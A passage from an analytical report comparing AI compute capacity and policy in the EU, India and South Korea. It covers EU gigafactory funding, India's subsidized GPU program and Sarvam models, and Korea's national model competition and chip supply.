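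At their minimum full size, the seven sites would have 600,000 H100e in total, about three-quarters of what New Carlisle had in October 2026. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, a site with 100,000 H100e needs only 83 megawatts for its computing equipment, far less than the gigawatt the name suggests. Bidders may offer more than the minimum, and they score higher if they do.

The €30 billion usually cited for the program includes money that is not yet secured. EU contributions to all seven sites would total €5 billion. Member states would match that, and the Commission expects at least €20 billion from private investors (CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*). But only €1 billion of the EU's share is in the current budget. The other €4 billion depends on the budget after 2027, which governments have not yet agreed on.

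Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU chose to buy computing time from each gigafactory once it is working rather than help pay for construction. The EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure, and member states must contribute at least as much as the EU. This protects taxpayers if a site never opens, but each consortium has to raise €4–5 billion before it receives any public money.

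EuroHPC JU launched the call on July 30 with a deadline of November 12. In November it moved the deadline for medium sites to February because some governments needed more time to approve their contributions, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The original plan was to choose the winners in early 2027, which now looks difficult for the medium sites. After signing a contract, a consortium has 18 months to start operating and up to 12 more for the expansion. A site with a contract in mid-2027 could therefore open at the end of 2028 and reach full size a year later, provided the new budget includes the money.

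The bidders include a Nordic and Baltic group with Nokia, the telecommunications company Telia and the British cloud company Nscale. The group wants to split its compute among sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026). Splitting it this way would suit inference better than training. Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) reports that Spain's bid, with Telefónica and the bank Santander, was well behind the EU's schedule in September.

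### Could Europe reach 15% of world compute?

At the end of November 2026, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030, as EUbusiness (2026) reports in *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy*. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts the current share at about 5%, down from 6–7% in early 2025. It projects that the share will rise briefly to 8% in 2028, then fall to slightly above 5% by 2031.

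The forecast measures compute in gigawatts. It assumes that the world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data centers at the start of 2026 and will have about 370 in 2031. Annual growth would slow from a factor of 2.2 to 1.25 because chipmakers can get only a limited number of ASML's machines. For Europe, the forecast adds up known and announced AI data centers of at least 10 megawatts. The total is about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and almost 21 in 2031, when it would be 5.6% of the world total.

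These assumptions imply a world total of about 300 gigawatts in 2030, so the envoy's 15% target would require 45 gigawatts in Europe, more than 20 times its present capacity, within four years. At New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt, the additional 43 gigawatts would cost about $1.6 trillion. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has said Europe needs €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026), and the data centers alone would cost nearly three times that. They would use as much power as about 70% of France's nuclear fleet can generate. Even in the optimistic version of the Europe 2031 scenario, Europe does not reach 15% until 2031.

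At their minimum full sizes, the gigafactories would use about half a gigawatt, less than 0.2% of the world total in 2030, so nearly all the growth would have to come from private projects.

The forecast of 5% could be too high, because it assumes that companies will build most of what they have announced. France accounts for 37% of the European total in 2031, or almost 8 gigawatts, more than five times the full grid connection planned for Fouju. If France built only half of that, Europe's share would fall to about 4.6%. The forecast's figures also suggest a low share in 2026. If world capacity grows by a factor of 2.2 during the year and Europe ends it with 2 gigawatts, Europe's share will be only 3%. The database could be missing some sites, however, since companies don't announce every project and ordinary data centers hold some AI chips. Slower construction in the United States would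 also raise Europe's share.

These shares count all compute hosted in Europe, whoever owns it. The forecasters argue that other countries would hesitate to cut off a continent that owned a meaningful share of the world's compute. That argument is much weaker for an American company's data center in Europe, because the US government can pressure its owner.

### The United Kingdom, Germany and Norway

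Most of Europe's AI compute is in the Nordic countries, which have cheap hydropower and cool air. Europe 2031 forecasts that Norway will have 9% of the European total in 2031, about 1.9 gigawatts. Norway has fewer than six million people and no leading model developer, so much of that compute would serve foreign customers, as in Malaysia.

Germany also has 9% in the forecast, although its economy is more than twice as large as the Nordic countries' combined. Its best-known model developer, Aleph Alpha, concentrates on governments and regulated industries instead of competing at the frontier, as Mealha notes. Germany has old industrial areas whose existing grid connections could supply a gigawatt or more each, and Europe 2031 describes these areas as good places for data centers.

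The United Kingdom has the strongest researchers of the three, thanks largely to Google DeepMind, but DeepMind's parent company is American. Data center developers plan at least one British site of more than 500 megawatts. Britain can't host a gigafactory because the sites must be in EU countries, though British companies can join a consortium. France is the only one of the four with both an independent AI model developer near the top group and plans for more than a gigawatt at one site.

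### Should Europe build at frontier scale?

Supporters of building AI gigafactories say Europe will otherwise depend on American companies for a technology its whole economy needs. The United States has changed its chip rules repeatedly since 2022, and a government that restricts chips could also restrict access to models. The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of more than 3,000 AI companies, supports the gigafactories for this reason and calls them critical infrastructure. The forum's members would also be among the first to benefit from cheap computing time.

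Critics doubt that Europe has enough demand. Only about 13.5% of EU businesses use AI, and a company that wants to sort invoices or answer customers' questions can often use a small model. Mistral and others already sell such models, and anyone can download strong Chinese ones. The critics argue that public money would do more good helping ordinary businesses adopt AI. Open Future adds that very large sites steer European developers toward the kind of AI that needs them.

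The gigafactories' rules partly support the critics. Operators may use American cloud companies as their main early customers, and those companies would keep control of their own services on the site. The consortium's leader must be EU-owned and EU-controlled, but most of the chips will come from American suppliers, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure them. Speakers in the Assemblée nationale have made a similar complaint about Fouju. They fear it could house American technology companies and make France more dependent on the United States and the UAE.

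Considering training and inference separately resolves part of the disagreement. Businesses that adopt AI widely need a lot of inference, even with small models, so Europe could use many more chips without training a frontier model. Inference also works well on medium-sized sites in several countries, which is roughly what the EU is planning. If American companies restricted their services, Europe could run Mistral's or other open-weight models on those chips, though these would be some months behind the American models.

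Frontier training is harder to justify at the planned scale. A gigafactory with 100,000 H100e could match GPT-5's training computation in under three weeks if one developer used all of it. But it would reach that size around the end of 2029, more than four years after GPT-5 came out, and many customers would share it. New Carlisle alone should have about 1.75 million H100e by early 2028. A serious attempt to reach the frontier would need most of Europe's money and chips at one or two sites, under a developer that could use them. Mistral is the obvious candidate, but governments that each want a site in their own country would have to agree to pay for one in France or Sweden.

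## India

The Indian government subsidizes AI chips for startups and researchers, while large companies plan much bigger data centers of their own. There are at most 45,000 subsidized chips, with 5–6% as much compute as Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana. Google, Reliance and others have announced campuses many times larger than the subsidized chip pool, but most of this capacity doesn't exist yet. Indian startups have used the subsidized chips to train several models from scratch. The best known, Sarvam 105B, works in 22 Indian languages, though a smaller open-weight model from Google often does better in those languages.

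### How the IndiaAI Mission works

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹103.72 billion (about $1.25 billion). In 2026 Anthropic was on course to spend that much on compute every three weeks. Compute accounts for 44% of the mission's budget, according to Hindustan Times' *10 FIRMS SET TO PROVIDE 14K GPUS*. The rest pays for models, datasets, courses and startup finance, among other things.

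The government mostly rents chips instead of buying them. Cloud companies bid to supply each type of chip, and the others must match the lowest bid to take part. Startups, universities and public bodies then apply for hours of chip time through an online portal. Larger requests go through extra review (Singh, 2026, *India's AI compute race*).

Officials usually give the price as ₹65 (about 70 US cents) per GPU per hour, but the best chips for training cost more. The government told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, that the average lowest bid was ₹115 and that it would pay up to 40% of users' costs. At the full 40%, users would pay ₹69, close to the advertised price. An H100 costs around ₹140 before the subsidy and ₹84 after it, which is still very cheap. In the first round of bidding, E2E Networks offered H100s for ₹170 an hour, a 65% discount from ₹480, according to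 PIB, the government's press office.

Despite the low price, many of the chips are unused. veda.ng, a personal website that compiles official records on the program, cites an Economic Times report that suppliers had committed 33,099 GPUs. The program had assigned 12,638 of these, and users were running 7,418. Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes this to slow installation, slow allocation and customers' lack of money. The agency in charge had received ₹401 crore by February 2026, less than 4% of the five-year budget.

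Demand was still weak in October, when an official said there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now" (Business Standard, *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). The government decided to let suppliers rent their chips to foreign customers at commercial prices. For the next 10,000 GPUs, it also promised to buy five years of computing time and pass it on to users.

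That promise could be expensive. At the average bid of ₹115, running 10,000 GPUs continuously for five years would cost about ₹5,000 crore, more than the Mission's compute budget of ₹4,563 crore. If users paid their usual 60%, the government's share would be about ₹2,000 crore, but it would also have to cover any unused hours.

Most awards are small. By August 2026 the program had approved 237 projects with a total of 9.3 million GPU hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The average project gets about 39,000 hours, enough to run 54 GPUs for a month, which is plenty for adapting an existing model but far too little for training a large one.

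### What the chips add up to

IndiaAI, the agency that runs the program, has published an undated list of 45,081 chips from 14 suppliers. The conversion below uses the manufacturers' 8-bit ratings.

| Chips | Number | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 24,412 | 1 | 24,400 |
| Nvidia B200 | 8,192 | 2.3 | 18,600 |
| Google Trillium | 5,548 | 0.9 | 5,100 |
| AMD MI300X and MI325X | 1,224 | 1.3 | 1,600 |
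| Nine-tenths of an H100 or less, from several makers | 5,705 | 0.1–0.9 | 1,400 |

The total is about 51,000 H100e, or 6% of New Carlisle's 818,000. It may be a little high, because a minister gave a count of 38,231 chips in March 2026, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). With the same mix of chips, that count would equal about 43,000 H100e, and the 7,418 chips in use would equal about 8,400 H100e, or 1% of New Carlisle's total.

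These chips are also spread among many suppliers, so no developer could use all of them for one training run. The Indian data-center company Yotta offers more than half of the compute on the list. About a fifth of the chips are in Google's cloud and are offered to the program through two Indian companies. Google runs these chips, although the Indian government decides who gets a subsidy to use them.

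### Sarvam, BharatGen and the other supported models

The government received more than 500 proposals for Indian models and chose 12 teams, which are working on 20 models. Sarvam AI, a startup in Bengaluru, has produced the largest language models so far. BharatGen, a group led by the university IIT Bombay, has made smaller ones. These four are all trained from scratch:

| Model | Parameters | Languages |
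|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | 105 billion | 22 Indian languages and English |
| Sarvam 30B | 30 billion | 22 Indian languages and English |
| BharatGen Param2 | 17 billion, 2.4 billion active at a time | 22 Indian languages and English |
| BharatGen PARAM-1 | 2.9 billion | Hindi and English |

The BharatGen figures come from *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil model. According to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the company trained both models entirely in India on the Mission's chips.

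Sarvam received 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU hours. That is twice the total for the 237 ordinary projects, so officials must be counting awards to model developers separately. The compute reportedly cost ₹247 crore, of which the government paid 40%. In return, the government may get 1–2% of the company, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*.

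Those chips could have supported a much larger training run than the one for Sarvam 105B. At a fifth of their rated speed, they could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in six months, six times Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2. Sarvam trained its 105B model on 12 trillion tokens. If the model uses about a tenth of its parameters for each token, its main training run took around 7.6 × 10²³ operations, which the chips could do in less than a week. Sarvam also needed compute for experiments, failed runs, its smaller model and later stages of training, but a shortage of chips probably wasn't the only thing that kept the model small.

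Other teams have released a video generator, a speech model and ZenteiQ's Dhir models, which have 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. In November, at least four teams still had models to release, and officials expected these to take another 12–15 months.

The most recent launch was Chariot-1, a language model and a speech generator. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes both as trained from scratch in India. Models process text in tokens, and tokenizers designed mainly for English often break words in Indian languages into many pieces, which makes each page slower and more expensive to process. To reduce this, Chariot maps 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts to 350 shared letters. In the best case, a text needs 2.5 times fewer tokens than with OpenAI's tokenizer, which would make it 60% cheaper to process at the same price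 per token.

### How good the models are

On general tests, Sarvam 105B does well in mathematics. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B* reports that the model scores 88.3% on AIME 2025, an American competition for high-school students, and 96.7% when it can use software tools. But such tests no longer separate the best models from weaker ones. On BrowseComp, which requires finding obscure facts on the web, the model scores 49.5%.

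Sarvam AI also says its model wins 90% of head-to-head comparisons in Indian languages. The results in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) are less flattering. The paper compares Sarvam's models with Gemma 4, Google's family of small open-weight models:

| Test | Sarvam 105B | Sarvam 30B | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language quality, Indic Alpaca-Eval | 3.34 | 2.51 | 3.96 | 3.93 |
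| Language quality, IndiVibe | 3.64 | 2.88 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Language and script | 79.7 | 64.7 | 75.8 | 71.1 |

Sarvam 105B leads only on the combined language and script test, though it has more than three times as many parameters as either Gemma model. A 30-billion-parameter model from Gnani, another startup that the Mission supports, scored less than half as high as Gemma 4 31B on all three tests.

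Gemma also has a clear advantage in factual knowledge. On the questions in *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), Gemma 4 31B scored 62.2% in English and Sarvam 30B scored 48.7%. Although Sarvam 30B is an Indian model, the gap was larger in Indian languages, at between 17 and 28 points, and was widest in Hindi. An older Gemma model graded the answers, which may have favored Gemma somewhat, although grading facts leaves less room for bias than grading style. Gemma 4 31B also uses all its parameters for every token, while Sarvam 30B uses only some of them.

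India has no agreed test for comparing AI models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that no Indian-language benchmark had become a common standard among the main developers. In Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026), an unnamed official claimed that some domestic models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models. That figure means very little without a named test, because the gap between two models varies so much from test to test.

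### Visakhapatnam, Jamnagar and the February 2026 summit

The companies planning large private sites have much more money than the IndiaAI Mission. In October 2025 Google announced that it would spend about $15 billion over five years on an AI campus in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, with the Indian companies AdaniConneX and Airtel. Google plans about a gigawatt of capacity. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, that would provide 1.2 million H100e, more than 20 times the Mission's total. But at New Carlisle's cost per megawatt, $15 billion would pay for only about 400 megawatts, including the chips, so filling the site would cost considerably more.

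Companies announced several other plans at the India AI Impact Summit, which the government hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. Reliance, the conglomerate that owns India's largest mobile network, promised $110 billion over seven years for AI and its infrastructure. It said the first 120 megawatts of data center capacity would open in the second half of the year, including at Jamnagar on the west coast. OpenAI agreed to use 100 megawatts of capacity from the Tata group, with an option to expand to a gigawatt.

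Yotta plans to install 95,000 Nvidia GPUs near Delhi for $7.5 billion, according to Compute Forecast's *Yotta’s $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India’s AI Race*. If these are GB300s, they would provide about 240,000 H100e, almost five times the total on the Mission's list.

Very little of this can have been operating in late 2026. India's data centers of all kinds totaled roughly 1.5 gigawatts in 2025, and most ran ordinary services. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already rent out AI chips from their Indian cloud regions but don't publish how many they have there.

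The owners and users of the new chips will differ by site. In Visakhapatnam, Google would own the chips and use them for its own products and cloud customers, while its Indian partners supply buildings, power and cables. OpenAI would be the main user of the Tata site. Reliance is the clearest case of an Indian company that could both own many chips and use them itself, to serve its more than 500 million mobile customers. Yotta would also own its chips, but it could rent them to anyone.

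India's February 2026 budget gave foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on income from serving customers abroad from Indian data centers. This may attract more foreign users. India could then, like Malaysia but on a larger scale, host many chips that serve people in other countries.

The summit changed the public program less. The government announced 20,000 more GPUs, which would bring the planned total to 58,000, according to Elets eGov. Adding the 10,000 from the latest bidding round to the earlier counts gives 48,000–55,000. Sarvam launched its two models at the event, which gave India a domestic alternative to show visitors, according to Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026). News emerged a few weeks later that four-fifths of the Mission's existing GPUs were idle.

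### What holds India back

A one-gigawatt campus running all year uses about half a percent of the electricity India generates, so the country can supply a few such campuses. Delivering that much power to one place without interruption is harder. Rajesh Chhabra of the software company Acronis told Singh that power supply and grid reliability could become as serious a constraint as GPU shortages. Coal provides most of India's electricity, and solar power needs backup at night, as in the Gulf.

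Water is a problem mainly where cities are already short of it. A 1-gigawatt site cooled entirely by evaporation would use about 35,000 cubic meters a day, scaling up from the earlier estimate for Malaysia. That would supply a quarter of a million people at the Indian planning standard of 135 liters per person a day. Coastal sites could use seawater instead.

Assembling land can also take years, because a large campus needs hundreds of hectares and the average Indian farm is about one hectare. Reliance avoids much of this delay at Jamnagar, where it already has an industrial site. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy estimate that building a year faster would lift India from fifth to second place in their comparison of data-center economics.

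India imports its AI chips, and the government acknowledges on its Digital India website that GPUs come mainly from one country. A US rule of January 2025 would have capped chip exports to India, but the US dropped it that May. India isn't among the five countries that the November 2026 rule identifies as having a high risk of diversion. Tom's Hardware's *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years* describes the government's plan to reduce its dependence on imported GPUs. India could design a GPU in two years, but it would still need a foreign factory to make it, since the chip plants India has approved so far mostly package chips or make older types.

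Experienced researchers may be even harder to get than chips. Many Indians who could lead a frontier project work in the United States. One is Ashish Vaswani, first author on the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most modern language models. He studied engineering in India but built a career and a company in America. India also spends only about 0.65% of its GDP on research and development, compared with more than 2.5% in China and about 5% in South Korea. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that general AI courses won't fill the gap, because India lacks people who work on new model designs and training data.

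### Should India build a frontier model?

In Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026), Sarvam co-founder Vivek Raghavan argues that India needs its own models and warns against depending on systems that foreigners control. Hari Balaji of the consulting firm EY has a similar aim and would give the subsidized GPUs to a few strong teams, because large training runs benefit so much from scale.

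Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the IT company Infosys, has long thought India should leave the giant models to Silicon Valley and concentrate on cheap applications that many Indians can use. Many startups seem to agree. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, told Singh that more than 60% of startups asking for access want the chips for inference, though training still takes up about 80% of the GPU hours.

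Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, objects to the spending on chips for another reason. Sahdev argues that computing gets cheaper every year without India's help and the chips will soon be outdated, whereas nobody else is likely to collect good data in India's many languages. Subbarao makes the same point: "50,000 H100s will not save you if you have a thin training corpus." The cost of reaching any given level of capability does fall quickly, but a country trying to reach the frontier has to spend more every year because the frontier keeps advancing.

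At present, cost alone nearly rules out building a frontier model in India. OpenAI spent $16 billion on compute in 2025, about 13 times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget. Only a company with resources like Reliance's could try to match that spending, and it would still have to recruit the researchers.

The arguments for and against building smaller Indian models are more evenly balanced. Google's Gemma often beats Sarvam in Indian languages, so a school or hospital that just wants good answers in Hindi would often do better to download Gemma. But training from scratch teaches Indian engineers skills they can't learn by adapting someone else's model, and those skills would matter if Google and the Chinese companies stopped publishing their models. Better language data would help with either approach, so Sahdev's proposal is a safer use of public money than more idle GPUs.

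Sarvam now relies partly on foreign models. In November 2026 it began selling access to Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, on GPUs in India. This caused anger because Sarvam had received public support to build Indian models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026). Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026) reports that the government denied any misuse and that Sarvam said it had bought the GPUs with private money. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?*, blame government policy more than Sarvam, arguing that India has backed a few selected companies without building the wider industry to support them.

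The government may soon create some of that demand itself. Officials told Business Standard that they might ask defense and other critical departments to avoid foreign models entirely. This would give Indian developers reliable customers, but some departments would have to work with weaker models. A better reason for such a ban than secrecy is that nobody can yet fully check a model for hidden behavior its developer trained into it. The army could keep its secrets without a ban by running a downloaded foreign model on computers with no outside connection.

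## South Korea: competitive models with little domestic compute

South Korea is nearly the opposite of Malaysia, with competitive models but little domestic compute. Its companies ranked third in notable models in 2025, but in June 2026 Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy listed it among US allies with no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. That still seems true of individual sites. By November the government had secured chips equivalent to about 48,000 H100s, 6% of the capacity at the New Carlisle data center, but these are shared among several operators. The country's first very large AI data center won't open before the second half of 2027.

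### The national model competition

In 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT started a competition to develop Korean models that perform at least 95% as well as the latest global ones. Fifteen groups applied, and in August the ministry chose five, led by SK Telecom (the largest mobile operator), Naver Cloud (part of the company behind Korea's main search engine), LG AI Research, NC AI (an offshoot of a game company) and the startup Upstage. The state supports the teams with chips and eliminates some of them after each round.

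In the first elimination, in January 2026, the ministry had to decide what makes a model Korean. It let teams use open-source designs and code but required them to train the parameters from scratch. Naver's model used a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen, with the parameters Alibaba had trained. A vision encoder turns images into numbers the rest of the model can process. Naver argued that the encoder was a standard, replaceable component, but the ministry decided that the model failed the independence requirement and eliminated Naver. It also eliminated NC AI, which had the lowest score.

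Upstage had faced a more serious accusation from the head of another startup, who said it had derived its model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu. The evidence was that certain parameters that rescale signals between layers looked almost identical in the two models. This was weak evidence, because these parameters are mostly positive and similar in size, so they can look alike even in unrelated models. Upstage showed its training records in public, and the accuser apologized.

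The rule on parameters still allows teams to borrow heavily from other models. SK Telecom's A.X K2 matches DeepSeek-V3 in the number and width of its layers and the number and size of its experts. According to SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the company also adopted DeepSeek's method for handling long texts and trained the model partly on Nvidia's public datasets and on text generated by "stronger open-source models". Training from scratch therefore shows that a team can carry out a large training run, but not that it could do so without foreign research.

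This rule makes sense if the main purpose is to build Korean skills. It does less for security of supply, because Alibaba can't take back an encoder that Naver has already downloaded. The project also lost one of Korea's most experienced developers because of the rule. Naver, which trained an 82-billion-parameter Korean model on 1,024 Nvidia A100s in 2021, chose not to reenter the competition.

The ministry had planned to eliminate only one team in January, so it opened an extra place and gave it to the startup Motif Technologies. Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that this rule change drew criticism.

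### How SK Telecom trained its models

SK Telecom has described its training in unusual detail, and the figures for A.X K1 come from its *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). The last row is six operations multiplied by the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens.

| | A.X K1 | A.X K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 519 billion | 688 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 33 billion | 33 billion |
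| Training tokens | about 10 trillion | about 8.5 trillion |
| Nvidia chips | 1,024 H200s, later 1,536 | 512 B200s |
| Planned main training time | 75 days | 70 days |
| Operations | about 2.0 × 10²⁴ | about 1.7 × 10²⁴ |

The 512 B200s provide about 1,200 H100e. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, they would need only about 1 megawatt for computing equipment. They were probably in SK Telecom's Haein cluster in Seoul, which has more than 1,000 B200s and was selected by the government for the national project. Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train GPT-5 is nearly 40 times what A.X K2 needed. The New Carlisle data center could in principle complete A.X K2's training run in about an hour and a half.

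Compute clearly limited SK Telecom's A.X K2. The company had about 16.2 trillion tokens of text but only enough compute to train on half of them, so it selected the most useful text and kept the most difficult for the later stages of training. A.X K2 still improved on its predecessor on every test, by more than 30 percentage points on some, with slightly less computation. Better data and methods partly made up for the shortage of chips, as they have for Chinese developers.

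LG has also moved to very large models. The name of its first competition model, K-EXAONE-236B-A23B, indicates 236 billion total parameters, 23 billion of them active (*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, 2026). The model's successor is more than three times as large, according to *'K-엑사원' 독파모 3차수 진출* (박, 2026). Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research, said that small models alone couldn't close the gap with the global technology companies, and acknowledged that LG's improvement since the first round might look modest.

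### Test results and Motif's elimination

In August 2026 the ministry used the testing firm Artificial Analysis for part of the second evaluation. Lee's article on Motif gives the scores, and *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개* (서, 2026) lists the winners of the individual parts.

| Team | Model | Artificial Analysis score | Other parts won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Motif 3 | 47 | none |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | none |
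| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | Korean state agency's tests, ratings by startup heads |
| LG | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | expert panel, ratings by the public |

Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and was the best model from outside the United States and China, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). It was still some way behind the frontier. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 55, though the comparison is rough because the tests seem to have changed. The August version had nine tests, according to iNews24's *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'* (2026), and the October version had ten.

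The ministry eliminated Motif anyway. The Artificial Analysis score counted for 25 of the 100 points, and the ministry appears to have divided each score by four, which reduced Motif's 16-point lead over LG to 4. No model comes close to 100 on this index, so much of the 25-point scale went unused. If the ministry had given Motif the full 25 points and scaled the other teams to match, its lead over LG would have been 8.5. That might have saved Motif, because the gaps between first and last place were only 2.4 points in the expert assessment and 5 in the user ratings.

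Some people suspected teams of tuning their models to the tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate, and the firm found no evidence of systematic memorization, as 안 (2026) reports in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*. Officials said Motif lost because its model was less usable and less widely applicable. The ministry rejected Motif's objection in September.

Usability is a reasonable criterion for a model that the government wants companies to adopt. But the project aims for 95% of the best models' performance, so it is odd to drop the team that came 10 points closer than any other.

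The three remaining teams will compete until the end of January 2027, and the ministry plans to choose two finalists in February. In the meantime it is providing about 1,000 B200s, up from 768 in the first half of 2026. Each team probably gets that many, since officials put the rental cost at 40 billion won (about $30 million) per team for six months. If all three teams shared 1,000 chips, the price would be about $20 per chip per hour, far above normal rates. At the speed of A.X K2's training, 1,000 B200s could perform about 8.5 × 10²⁴ operations in six months, an eighth of the estimate for GPT-5's training.

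The government now considers this too little. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, had changed the scale of the competition, according to ZDNet Korea's *독파모 끝까지 간다* (2026). Ryu described a separate frontier program with about 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state equity and a similar amount of private money. Companies outside the current domestic competition could apply, so Motif and Naver might return. At New Carlisle's cost per unit of compute, the combined $7 billion would buy about 145,000 H100e, which could perform as much computation as GPT-5's training used in about two weeks. But parliament still had to approve the budget in December, and the government had not decided who would build the model.

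### The 260,000 Nvidia chips

In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply about 260,000 chips to South Korea. Naver was to get 60,000, and the government, Samsung, SK and Hyundai up to 50,000 each. 新浪网's *英伟达将为韩国供应26万块GPU* (2026) puts the total value at up to 14 trillion won, or about $40,000 per chip, so Korea seems to have secured an allocation but not a discount. If all the chips were B200s, they would provide about 600,000 H100e, roughly three-quarters of what New Carlisle has now. Samsung and Hyundai want many of theirs for factories, robots and vehicles, so only some of the total would be available for language models.

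Nvidia reaffirmed the plan on November 13, 2026, the day after it announced the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The minister's update, in 안 (2026), *배경훈 부총리 "젠슨 황 사임에도 GPU 공급·협력 계속"*, covers only the government's 50,000:

- about 21,000 secured
- about 14,000 due by early 2027
- 15,000 to come through a planned national computing center

The first two figures are in B200 equivalents, so the number of physical chips may be smaller. CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026) gives a firmer minimum of 10,000 chips that had arrived and were in use. The government's compute already exceeds that of Mistral's first data center in France, but it is divided among several operators. *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급* (최, 2026) reports that even the 10,000 chips in the 2026 purchase are run by three companies, Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS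 and the startup Elice.

That purchase cost about 2 trillion won, or $150,000 per chip, including installation and operation. For 2027, the ministry planned to spend about 4 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, according to *정부, GPU 확보전 내년 '베라 루빈' 1만장 올인* (최, 2026). The cost per chip would double, though each chip is also much faster.

### Ulsan and the plan for 15 gigawatts

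SK Telecom and Amazon are building Korea's best-known AI data center in the southeastern industrial city of Ulsan. It began as a 100-megawatt project, and SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said in September 2026 that the planned expansion was nearing 900 megawatts (Lee (2026), in *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts*). If it were as power-efficient as Colossus 2, the data center could hold 120,000 H100e at 100 megawatts and about 1.1 million at 900 megawatts.

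SK's published budget of 7 trillion won ($5.2 billion) would pay for about 140 megawatts at New Carlisle's cost per megawatt, so it probably covers little more than the original project. If Amazon owns most of the chips, as it does in Indiana, Ulsan would raise Korea's share of hosted compute more than its share of owned compute. Korean developers would have to compete with Amazon's other customers to rent the chips.

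SK Telecom also plans to build a gigawatt-scale cloud with Nvidia, with the first site due in 2027, and up to 15 gigawatts of AI data centers across the country. The first stage of the 15 gigawatts would be 5 gigawatts, starting in 2029, according to Thailand Business News' *SK Telecom Pursues 15GW AI Data Center Buildout*. At New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt, all 15 would cost over $550 billion, almost a third of South Korea's annual economic output. They would use roughly a quarter as much electricity as the whole country does now. South Korea imports nearly all its fuel, and its grid has no links to other countries. Chey worried about making "huge investments" without much return.

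### What Korea's memory chips can and cannot buy

In AI hardware, South Korea is strongest in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. In 2025 the Korean companies SK hynix and Samsung made roughly four-fifths of the world's supply, and the American company Micron made most of the rest. Huawei's chipmaking has suffered because the company can't get enough HBM.

Memory chips give Korean companies bargaining power. In October 2025 OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK that covered memory supplies and data centers in Korea. Nvidia similarly announced its cloud project with SK Telecom on the same day as work with SK hynix on memory, which was in short supply, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia unveils AI infrastructure deals in South Korea*. Profits from memory can also help SK pay for data centers.

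But HBM is only one part of an AI chip. SK hynix sells it to Nvidia, TSMC makes the processors in Taiwan, and Korean developers must buy the finished chips at Nvidia's price. The memory makers are private companies whose best customers are abroad, so they have no obvious reason to give up sales so that Korean developers such as Upstage can buy cheaper chips.

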